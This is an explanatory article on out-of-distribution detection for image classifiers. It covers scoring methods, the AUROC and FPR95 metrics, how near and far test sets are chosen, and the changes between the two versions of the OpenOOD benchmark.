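# Near and Far Out-of-Distribution Tests for Image Classifiers, and Their Relation to Classification Accuracy

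## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an image shows none of the classes an image classifier has learned. A classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, with no option for "something else". CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, has ten classes, including bird, dog, ship and truck. A classifier trained on it will give a photograph of an apple one of those ten labels, often with high confidence. The detector then decides whether to accept that label or flag the image as unknown. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives practical examples of where this matters. Foreign material that could trigger allergies may appear on a food-sorting line, and a self-driving car may encounter an emergency scene unlike anything in its training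 images.

Images that belong to the known classes are in-distribution (ID). Researchers commonly divide images from unseen classes into near-OOD images, which resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images, which clearly do not. They report a detection score for each group, along with the classifier's accuracy on its own classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark with fixed test images and a fixed procedure. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, its near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and its far group contains digits, textures and scenes.

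An image can differ from the training distribution in two ways. A semantic shift changes what the image shows, such as the kind of object. A covariate shift changes how it looks, through blur, style or camera, while the class may stay the same. Zhang and colleagues define out-of-distribution by class, so for a classifier trained on dogs but not apples, a blurred dog is in-distribution and a sharp apple is not. Real test sets often mix the two shifts. Handwritten digits, for example, differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both content and style, so a detector could flag them for style alone. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, reports the complaint that early test sets rewarded detectors for doing this.

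### From image to decision

A neural network classifier works in stages. Most of its layers serve to turn the pixels into a vector of numbers, the features. The network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 of them. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class $k$, and this raw class score is the logit $z_k$. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

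$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Logits of 10, 8 and 7 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It therefore discards any information about the image contained in their overall level.

A detector computes a single score $S(x)$ for the image $x$ from some of these numbers. It accepts the image as known if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it otherwise. Sun and colleagues set the threshold $\lambda$ using known images alone, typically so that 95% of them pass, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unknown. Most of the research is about how to choose $S$.

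### Five basic scores

In the formulas below a higher score always means "more like the known classes". Some papers flip the sign, which changes nothing of substance.

The oldest of the five is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

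The intuition is that a classifier tends to be more confident about the kinds of image it learned from. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, so confidence can't be read as the probability of being right. But a detector only needs confidence to rank familiar kinds of image above unfamiliar ones, and a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

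The maximum logit skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

The maximum logit measures how strong the evidence for the best class is, regardless of how close the runner-up came. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, recommend it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Suppose two similar breeds of dog both receive a logit of 10 and every other class a logit near 0. The two breeds split nearly all the probability, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls to about 0.5 and the image looks suspect, even though the classifier is uncertain only about the breed. The maximum logit stays at 10. In their tests on CIFAR-10, whose classes are few and distinct, replacing the MSP with the maximum logit made almost no difference.

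The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pools the evidence for all the classes:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

An image scores high if its logits are high as a whole, though the largest dominates the sum. (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this score, and Liu and colleagues include a scaling factor, the temperature, which is set to 1 here.) The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for known images, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between known and unknown images. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

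Energy is still a standard component of detection scores. *TriScore* (2026) builds on it but first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes receive systematically larger logits than others even when the image contains no stronger evidence for them.

The other two scores ignore the logits and ask where the image lies among the features. Write $h$ for its feature vector, $\mu_c$ for the average feature vector of training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how features spread around those averages. The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, is

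$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

In its basic form, the Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, with differences counting for more in directions where the training features vary little. Lee and colleagues also slightly alter the input image and combine scores from several layers of the network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, these two additions raised the share of house-number images their detector caught from 54.5% to 96.4%. "Mahalanobis" results in two different papers may therefore come from rather different detectors.

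The formula suits classes whose features form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test for bell-shaped (Gaussian) features on their own network and found that the features failed it. Their alternative, the k-th nearest neighbour (KNN) score, makes no assumption about shape. It first scales every feature vector to length one, giving $\hat h = h / \lVert h \rVert$, then sorts the training images by their distance from the new one and takes the $k$-th:

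$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The detector treats an image as suspect if few training images lie close to it. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. A drawback is that the detector has to store the features of the training images.

### Post-hoc and training-based detectors

All five scores can work as post-hoc detectors, meaning they can be computed from the numbers a finished classifier produces, without retraining it. ODIN, a more elaborate post-hoc detector from *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), divides the logits by a constant and changes the image very slightly before computing the softmax score. It does not alter the classifier, which labels each accepted image using the original picture.

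Training-based detectors change the classifier's architecture, training objective or training data. Outlier exposure (OE), for example, adds auxiliary outlier images to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes for those images. A detector's category depends on how its classifier was obtained, so the same scoring formula can be used in both categories. Liu and colleagues use the energy score both on an ordinary classifier and on one they fine-tuned to widen the energy gap between known images and outliers.

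Post-hoc detectors can have settings to tune, and it is easy to tune them unfairly by accident. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings using 1,000 images held out from each outlier dataset they later tested it on. Zhang and colleagues object that such tuning leaks information about the supposed unknowns and produces overoptimistic results. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate tuning images from classes that do not appear in the test.

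### AUROC, FPR95 and ID accuracy

The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of false ones as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen known-class image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen-class image. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect ordering gives 100%.

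In a toy example, the score is the classifier's confidence. Four known images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, four near-OOD images score 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and four far-OOD images score 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one known and one OOD image in which the known image has the higher score.

| Confidence of known image | Near-OOD images below it | Far-OOD images below it |
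|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The near AUROC is 13/16, or 81%, and the far AUROC is 100%. Pooling the eight unseen images gives 29/32, or about 91%, but this figure doesn't show that every mistake involves a near-OOD image. A detector that scored about 91% on both groups would have the same pooled AUROC, but it would be better on near-OOD images and worse on far ones.

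AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of unseen-class images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. Lower is better. With only four known-class images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.55. The detector then accepts two of the four near-OOD images, an FPR95 of 50%, and none of the far-OOD images, an FPR95 of 0%. Some papers, including Lee and colleagues', report the complement, which is the share of unseen-class images rejected.

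FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on texture images, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy did better at the single threshold FPR95 uses but worse over the full range of thresholds. FPR95 also varies widely with the choice of test images. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on a single network, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 9% of house-number images and KNN accepted 28%, but on photographs of scenes Mahalanobis accepted 84% and KNN 48%.

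The name FPR95 can mislead because "positive" can refer to either class. The definition above treats known images as positive. Yang and colleagues did the same in the first OpenOOD, as did Liang and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. OpenOOD v1.5 treats the OOD images as positive. Its FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, so it measures false alarms rather than missed OOD images. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found that papers that cite one another switch between the two versions without notice.

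AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. FPR95 can change, though in the toy case both versions happen to give 50% for the near group. If the most confident near-OOD image scores 0.92 instead of 0.85, the two versions differ. With known images as positive, the threshold that accepts all of them also accepts two of the four near-OOD images, so FPR95 is 50%. With near-OOD images as positive, the detector must flag everything up to 0.92 to catch all four, including three of the four known images, so FPR95 is 75%. The AUROC is 12/16 in both cases. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers count the same class as positive.

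A detector can get an AUROC of 100% by ordering every pair correctly, even if the margins are so small that there is almost no room for error in setting the threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the usual metrics for taking little account of the threshold, and proposes a measure that penalises poor separation between known and unseen scores. AUROC and FPR95 also don't reflect how rare unseen images are. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of known images and catches 95% of unseen ones. In a set of 10,000 images of which 100 are unseen, it flags 95 unseen images and 495 known ones, so about five in six flags are false alarms.

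ID accuracy is the share of known-class test images that the classifier labels correctly, before the detector rejects any. A post-hoc detector that leaves the classifier's labels alone cannot change it, so Zhang and colleagues list the same 95.06% for every post-hoc method on CIFAR-10. Retraining can raise or lower it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one training-based detector had an accuracy of 93.64% against 94.21% for the ordinary classifier, while a different training objective raised it to 95.07%. ID accuracy does not reflect the known images that the detector wrongly rejects. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images rejects one in twenty, including many that the classifier labeled correctly. This loss is one of several things that people mean by a "trade-off" between detection and classification.

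## How near and far test sets are chosen

Researchers have no representative sample of out-of-distribution images, so they test on other public datasets instead. By the late 2010s, the usual tests for a CIFAR-10 classifier were random noise, SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), LSUN (pictures of scenes) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs from 200 classes of the much larger ImageNet collection).

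### Why the early tests were too easy

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argued that success on these tests is weak evidence that a detector can recognise new kinds of object. CIFAR-10 pictures show an object in the foreground. Noise, house numbers and scenes differ from them in simple pixel statistics, so a detector can tell them apart without recognising anything. Tiny ImageNet pictures do show objects, but every dataset carries traces of how its makers collected and processed the pictures, and a detector may rely on those traces instead. Tiny ImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are already CIFAR-10 classes.

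To show how little a detector needed, Ahmed and Courville built one without a neural network. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to CIFAR-10's pixel values in each colour channel and flagged images whose pixels were improbable under it. They scored the detector by average precision, the share of flagged images that are unseen, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the proportion of unseen images in the test.

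The pixel model reached 99.8% on resized LSUN scenes, 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures and 96.8% on cropped ones, but only 58.1% on cropped LSUN scenes. Most of those LSUN crops are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, and measuring how much edge a picture contains raised the figure to about 87.5%. But when the unseen images came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of training, the pixel model averaged 11.2%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

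Ahmed and Courville recommend that last test as the default. The experimenter trains ten classifiers, each with a different class left out, and scores how well the detector flags the missing class. Known and unseen images then come from the same source, so the detector can't rely on differences between datasets, and testing all ten classes keeps the result from depending on one easy split. Some classes are much harder to flag than others. With the MSP as the score, average precision was 49% for deer but 14% for automobiles, perhaps because trucks remained among the known classes.

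Five proposed subsets of ImageNet test finer distinctions: 12 hounds, 10 kinds of car, 9 colubrid snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi, with roughly 1,300 training images and 50 test images per class. For example, a classifier might be trained on the tarantula, the black widow and three other spiders, then tested on the wolf spider. The motivation is an app that identifies wildlife from photographs, which should send a possible new species to an expert rather than label it as a known one. The subsets are hard, and the MSP scored only 21% on spiders, where guessing gives 17%, and 19% on snakes, where guessing gives 11%.

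These proposals reflect Ahmed and Courville's view that a detector should flag a new kind of object, but not a new camera or a different image compression. What counts as new depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should just recognise the bed. Not every user will share this view of what a detector is for. Someone who runs a factory camera, for example, may well want to know that the lens is dirty.

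Holding out classes also has drawbacks. Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with much the same goal, has long used this method, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other four. Zhang and colleagues object that dividing one dataset leaves so few known and unseen classes that the test no longer resembles real use. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, add that a handful of classes is too few to establish what counts as a class. Suppose a classifier has learned a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat, and now sees a poodle and a Sphynx cat. Both animals are new if the labels mean breeds, but neither is new if the labels mean dog and cat. A classifier that has learned a hundred bird species has much better evidence about what separates one label from another.

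### Near and far as two regimes

Researchers can also keep the easy tests and report them separately instead of replacing them. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a near regime from a far one and points out that a single AUROC for a whole pair of datasets can't show how well a detector does in each regime.

Winkens and colleagues also argue that near cases are more common in practice. A system that detects diseases in medical images will often process scans of patients with unusual combinations of conditions, but rarely images from a completely broken sensor. They offer this as an illustration and give no counts from any hospital. The claim seems right for a clinic, where most images are scans of roughly the expected kind, but less obviously right for a public app where people can upload anything. They are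 also less strict than Ahmed and Courville about changes of camera or lighting, and accept that some applications will need to flag those too.

Choosing near and far test sets by similarity requires a way to measure it. Openness, a measure from open-set recognition, compares the number of classes in training with the number in the test. It ignores what the classes look like, so adding a hundred kinds of fruit to a test for a dog classifier raises openness as much as adding a hundred breeds of dog. Distances between raw pixel values are also inadequate, because they can identify images as similar only when they are nearly identical.

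### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues propose to measure similarity by how often a classifier trained on both the known and the out-of-distribution classes mistakes unseen out-of-distribution images for known classes. They call this measure the confusion log probability (CLP) and calculate it in three steps.

1. Train several classifiers on the known classes and the outlier classes together, each class with its own label.
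2. Show them outlier images that they have not trained on, and average the probabilities that the networks give to each class.
3. Add up the probability that falls on the known classes, average it over the outlier images, and take the logarithm.

With $N$ networks, known classes $K$ and a set $D$ of outlier test images, this is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(k \mid x), \qquad \text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{k \in K} c_k(x)\right)$$

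These networks are separate from the detector under test, which never trains on the outliers. They are trained to tell classes such as leopards and cats apart, so any confusion that remains suggests that the two look alike.

Suppose two networks are trained on the classes cat and truck, and the outliers are leopards. For one leopard photograph, the first network assigns a probability of 0.25 to cat and 0.01 to truck, and the second assigns 0.13 and 0.01. The averages are 0.19 and 0.01, so the known classes receive 0.20 in total. If two more leopard photographs get totals of 0.07 and 0.03, the mean of the three totals is 0.10 and the CLP is $\log 0.10 \approx -2.3$. Three photographs of oranges with totals of 0.002, 0.0007 and 0.0003 have a mean of 0.001 and a CLP of about $-6.9$. A CLP closer to zero means the outliers are nearer to the known classes, and a difference of 2.3 corresponds to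 a factor of ten in mean probability.

For the real calculation, Winkens and colleagues trained five networks on a combined 486 classes from CIFAR-10, SVHN, Places365 (photographs of scenes), random noise, and CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 different classes. Measured against CIFAR-10, leopards have a CLP of $-1.93$, meaning the networks assign about 15% of the probability to CIFAR-10 classes. Oak trees have a CLP of $-5.34$, or about 0.5%.

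The table gives their results for three pairs of datasets. Each range runs from the least similar outlier class to the most similar, and the fourth column shows the range converted back into probabilities.

| Known classes | Outliers | CLP range | Probability on known classes | Regime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% | near | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | near and far | 92.9% |
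| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | far | 99.5% |

Winkens and colleagues obtained these AUROCs with their own detector, which is related to the Mahalanobis score. They combined it with contrastive training, which pulls altered copies of the same photograph together in feature space and pushes different photographs apart, so that the features keep details that classification alone would discard. They also used label smoothing, which softens the training targets and tightens the cluster of features around each class. Without these two additions, the AUROCs were about 64%, 81% and 96%, so the improvement was much larger on the two pairs that contain near classes, and testing only on the easy pair would have missed most of it.

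For a fixed set of known classes, CLP tracks difficulty. Among the CIFAR-100 classes most similar to CIFAR-10, the detector without contrastive training did worse than chance. For images with a CLP above $-5$, contrastive training raised AUROC by 18 points. As one would expect, most of the remaining mistakes were pickup trucks and buses that the detector took for automobiles or trucks.

CLP works less well for comparing pairs with different sets of known classes. The range for the "near" pair lies entirely inside the range for the mixed pair, so the ranges alone don't show which is harder. On average, the five networks gave CIFAR-100 images an 8.9% probability of belonging to CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images a 1.5% probability of belonging to CIFAR-100, which correspond to CLPs of about $-2.4$ and $-4.2$. By this measure, the pair with CIFAR-10 as the known set is nearer, yet its AUROC is almost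 15 points higher. The likely reason is that CIFAR-100 is harder to learn. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, an ordinary classifier labels 77% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 95% for CIFAR-10. CLP doesn't account for how well the classifier has learned its known classes, because it measures only how much the images look alike.

The cut-off between near and far is also a choice. In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) recomputed CLP with three smaller networks and set the cut-off at $-6.5$, a value they picked by hand to separate their datasets. The labels of the two CIFAR pairs swapped. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 became near, with CLP from $-4.80$ to $-3.53$, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 became both near and far, with CLP from $-7.74$ to $-4.94$.

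Much of the reversal probably comes from a change in the formula. Winkens and colleagues add up the probability on all the known classes and report a range over outlier classes, whereas Keshtmand and colleagues compute a value for each known class separately. When a fixed amount of confusion spreads evenly over the known classes, splitting it by class lowers the logarithm by 4.6 for 100 classes and by 2.3 for ten. The two sets of ranges are therefore not comparable. The range for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, $-7.25$ to $-6.27$, also crosses the hand-picked line, though Keshtmand and colleagues treat the pair as far.

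CLP also requires labelled outliers and a newly trained set of networks for every collection of datasets. For far datasets, the networks classify almost every image correctly, so the ranking of these datasets depends on whether tiny probabilities are accurate, as Winkens and colleagues acknowledge. Most benchmarks use simpler rules to sort their test sets into near and far.

### Sorting by what the image shows

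The simplest rule is to sort test sets by what their images show. Zhang and colleagues do this for CIFAR classifiers, counting sets of other objects as near and sets of digits, textures or scenes as far. The rule requires no computation and does not depend on any detector's results.

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near sets as differing from the known images only in semantics, and far sets as also having an obvious change of style. When the known classes are handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the near sets are notMNIST, which contains letters, and FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Both count as near because they share MNIST's plain background. Clothing is hardly similar in meaning to digits, so "near" here means near in style.

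Classifying whole datasets as near or far also hides differences between their classes. CIFAR-100 counts as near to CIFAR-10 because it shows objects, but Winkens and colleagues found that, in their networks, its oranges and apples were more similar to house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes. In the table, the most confusable CIFAR-100 class gets several hundred times as much CIFAR-10 probability as the least confusable one. The near AUROC on CIFAR-100 therefore includes some images that are quite far.

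### Sorting by distance between classes

Vaze and colleagues' Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) sorts individual classes instead. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges concepts in a tree. For example, an elephant is a placental, which is a mammal, which is a vertebrate, which is an animal. SSB measures the distance between two classes by counting the steps between them in the tree.

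Vaze and colleagues use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, as the known classes. The candidates for unknown classes are the other classes in a cleaned version of the full ImageNet database, which has about 11,000 classes. For each candidate, they add up its distances to all the known classes. They sort the candidates by this total and select 1,000 classes for an "Easy" split and 1,000 for a "Hard" one. Each split has 50,000 images. The hard split, known as SSB-hard, is now one of the standard near sets.

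Adding up a candidate class's distances to all the known classes is a rough way to find close neighbours. Suppose there are three known classes. One candidate is 2 steps from the first and 12 from each of the others, a total of 26. Another is 8 steps from each of the three, a total of 24. The second counts as harder because its total is lower, but the first seems more likely to fool a classifier because it is very close to one known class.

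SSB also includes birds, cars and aircraft, for which difficulty depends on the most similar known class instead of a total. In the bird dataset, people have labelled every picture for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues profile each species by how often each attribute occurs in its pictures, then rank every unseen species by how closely its profile matches that of the most similar known species. For aircraft they use the manufacturer's own hierarchy. An easy unseen aircraft comes from a manufacturer with no known classes, a medium one from a known manufacturer but a new family, and a hard one from a known family, such as an Airbus A330-300 when the classifier knows the A330-200.

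Vaze and colleagues report that cars were the most troublesome. An easy unseen car shares its make with a known one, while the hardest share make, model and body type and differ only in the year. But a car's name is an unreliable guide to its appearance, because a model can change completely in a year or stay the same for ten. The medium and hard groups turned out so alike that the team merged them.

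On ImageNet, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the hard split than on the easy one for both detectors that Vaze and colleagues tried. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The choice of unseen classes therefore matters far more than their number, which counts against openness as a measure of difficulty.

### Generating images that look close

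Distance in a tree of words does not directly measure how similar images look. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that near and far have no clear definition and that the usual dataset pairs are fairly arbitrary. They separate whether an image looks like the training images from whether it means the same thing.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
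|---|---|---|
| **Looks similar** | in-distribution | near-OOD |
| **Looks different** | shifted | far-OOD |

A blurred or restyled picture of a dog belongs in the "shifted" cell. For the near cell, Mukhoti and colleagues generate pictures instead of collecting them, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that resemble its training data. They add two terms to the GAN's objective. One keeps the pictures visually close to the training images, as measured by a pretrained network whose comparisons agree well with human judgement. The other pushes the pictures away from every known class.

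For the second term, Mukhoti and colleagues use disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers to identify pictures that belong to no known class. They take the entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is) of the ensemble's average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1, the average prediction is evenly split and has an entropy of 0.69. Each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so the difference is 0.69. If both networks give cat and dog equal probability, all the entropies are 0.69 and the difference is zero. A large difference therefore means that the networks disagree, which tends to happen on unfamiliar images.

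Strong detectors did consistently worse on the generated pictures than on the conventional datasets. Models that did better on one kind of test also tended to do better on the other, and Mukhoti and colleagues take this as a sign that a separate OOD dataset may not be necessary. The method is better at ensuring visual closeness than a new meaning, because nothing in the objective requires the picture to show a coherent new object, and a malformed picture could make the ensemble's members disagree just as well. This kind of disagreement is also used as a measure of uncertainty to detect OOD images, so the choice of test images is not wholly independent of the detectors.

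### Sorting by observed difficulty

For ImageNet classifiers, Zhang and colleagues grouped test sets by how well detectors did on them, putting the hard sets in the near group and the easy ones in the far group. They didn't group the sets by content because, with 1,000 diverse classes in ImageNet, they found it hard or ambiguous to say which other datasets are near in meaning.

Putting a test set in the near group because detectors do badly on it is partly circular, since the finding that detectors do worse on near images then follows from how the sets were chosen. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K results, every method has a lower AUROC on the near group than on the far group. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted the sets by content, the order can reverse. For example, the MSP had an AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

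The circularity is limited because the rule fixes only the order of the groups, and only for the detectors that Zhang and colleagues looked at. It doesn't fix the size of the gap or ensure that the same sets will be hard for a new detector or a different classifier. SSB-hard also counts as near for an independent reason, since Vaze and colleagues had chosen its classes by their distance in the tree. Still, "near" means something different in the CIFAR and ImageNet halves of the benchmark, which matters when comparing their near AUROCs.

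Images that look nothing like the training data can still be hard to detect. Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and used the maximum logit as the score. Its AUROC was 77.7% on CIFAR-10 images but only 73.5% on random noise, and a stronger classifier showed the same pattern, with 83.2% and 78.9%. Noise does not resemble photographs of animals and furniture, but grouping test sets by observed difficulty would put it in the near group for these detectors, ahead of CIFAR-10.

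More extreme versions of the rule make detectors harder to compare fairly. ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 pictures selected because they fooled one network with the MSP as its detector. Zhang and colleagues regard results on it as biased, since the selection specifically handicaps the MSP. They also object to a proposal to sort unseen ImageNet pictures into levels of difficulty by each detector's own scores. The hardest level would then contain different pictures for different detectors, so nobody could compare the detectors' results directly. Fixed groups avoid that problem, even if they were chosen partly from past results.

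### The conventional pairings

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluation settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in the choice of test sets. OpenOOD v1.5 sets a standard list of near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for each training dataset. One of these datasets, ImageNet-200, is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing power. It uses the same OOD sets as ImageNet-1K, so results at the two scales are easy to compare.

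| Known classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The next table describes the sets. It gives the size of the official test set, before any removals, for the CIFAR sets, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST and SVHN.

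| Test set | What it contains | Images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs of 100 other classes, such as bottles, apples and leopards | 10,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes | 10,000 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 |
| SVHN | House numbers from street photographs | about 26,000 |
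| Textures | Close-ups of patterns and surfaces | 5,640 in the full set |
| Places365 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | about 35,200 |
| SSB-hard | 980 ImageNet classes outside the standard 1,000 | 49,000 |
| NINCO | Photographs that its makers selected by hand | 5,879 |
| iNaturalist | Plants photographed by naturalists | 10,000 |
| OpenImage-O | Varied pictures from the Open Images collection | about 17,000 |

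For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with known classes and set aside another 1,000, from 20 classes, for tuning detectors. That left about 7,800. The overlap is larger for CIFAR-100, for which Yang and colleagues had removed 2,502 pictures. The Places365 figure excludes 1,305 of about 36,500 scenes. For ImageNet, detectors are tuned on 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues report 980 classes and 49,000 images for SSB-hard, slightly fewer than the 1,000 classes and 50,000 images that Vaze and colleagues describe.

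Some test images of known classes are also set aside for tuning, which leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images and 45,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for the final test. In the benchmark's main results, near AUROC is the average over the two near sets, and far AUROC is the average over the three or four far sets. NINCO therefore counts as much as SSB-hard, though it has less than an eighth as many images.

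Each near group contains at least one set from the same source as the known images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both selected from an older collection of tiny web images, and SSB-hard comes from the full ImageNet database. This addresses part of Ahmed and Courville's complaint, because the known and test images share roughly the same collection quirks, without reducing the known classes to a handful. The other near set in each group does not guarantee this similarity. For example, Tiny ImageNet came from a different collection than CIFAR-10, so a detector might still rely on the difference in source.

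### What changed between the two versions of OpenOOD

Many older papers, including the one by Liang and colleagues that introduced ODIN, test on resized copies of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues exclude both copies from their benchmark because the resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. The pixel model described above scored 99% or more on these same files. The benchmark still includes the original Tiny ImageNet. An older result on "Tiny ImageNet" may refer to the resized copy, and a high score on that copy is not evidence of good near-OOD detection.

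The CIFAR near sets are the same in both versions. In the first version, by Yang and colleagues, the far sets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures and Places365. The later version changed only one of these, replacing FashionMNIST with SVHN. It also dropped a benchmark that used MNIST as the known set.

The test sets for ImageNet changed much more. In the first version, the far sets were Textures, MNIST and SVHN. Yang and colleagues listed four other sets separately: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a collection of species photographs. Version 1.5 drops MNIST, SVHN, ImageNet-O and the species photographs, adds SSB-hard and NINCO as the near group, and moves iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group. Those two sets were relabelled because they were easy compared with the new near sets, although their images were no further from ImageNet than before.

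The other main change is to the outliers used for training. Methods such as outlier exposure (OE) train on auxiliary outlier images, and in the first version some of those images came from the same classes as the test images. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turns detection into ordinary supervised classification, because the classifier has already seen labelled examples of classes that are supposed to be unknown. In version 1.5 the training outliers, like the tuning images, come from classes that are not in the test.

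For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove 203 that relate to CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 form the training outliers. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. They provide none for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to find images that don't overlap with the test sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's high near score on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the 597 outlier classes it trains on and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets, even though they share no classes.

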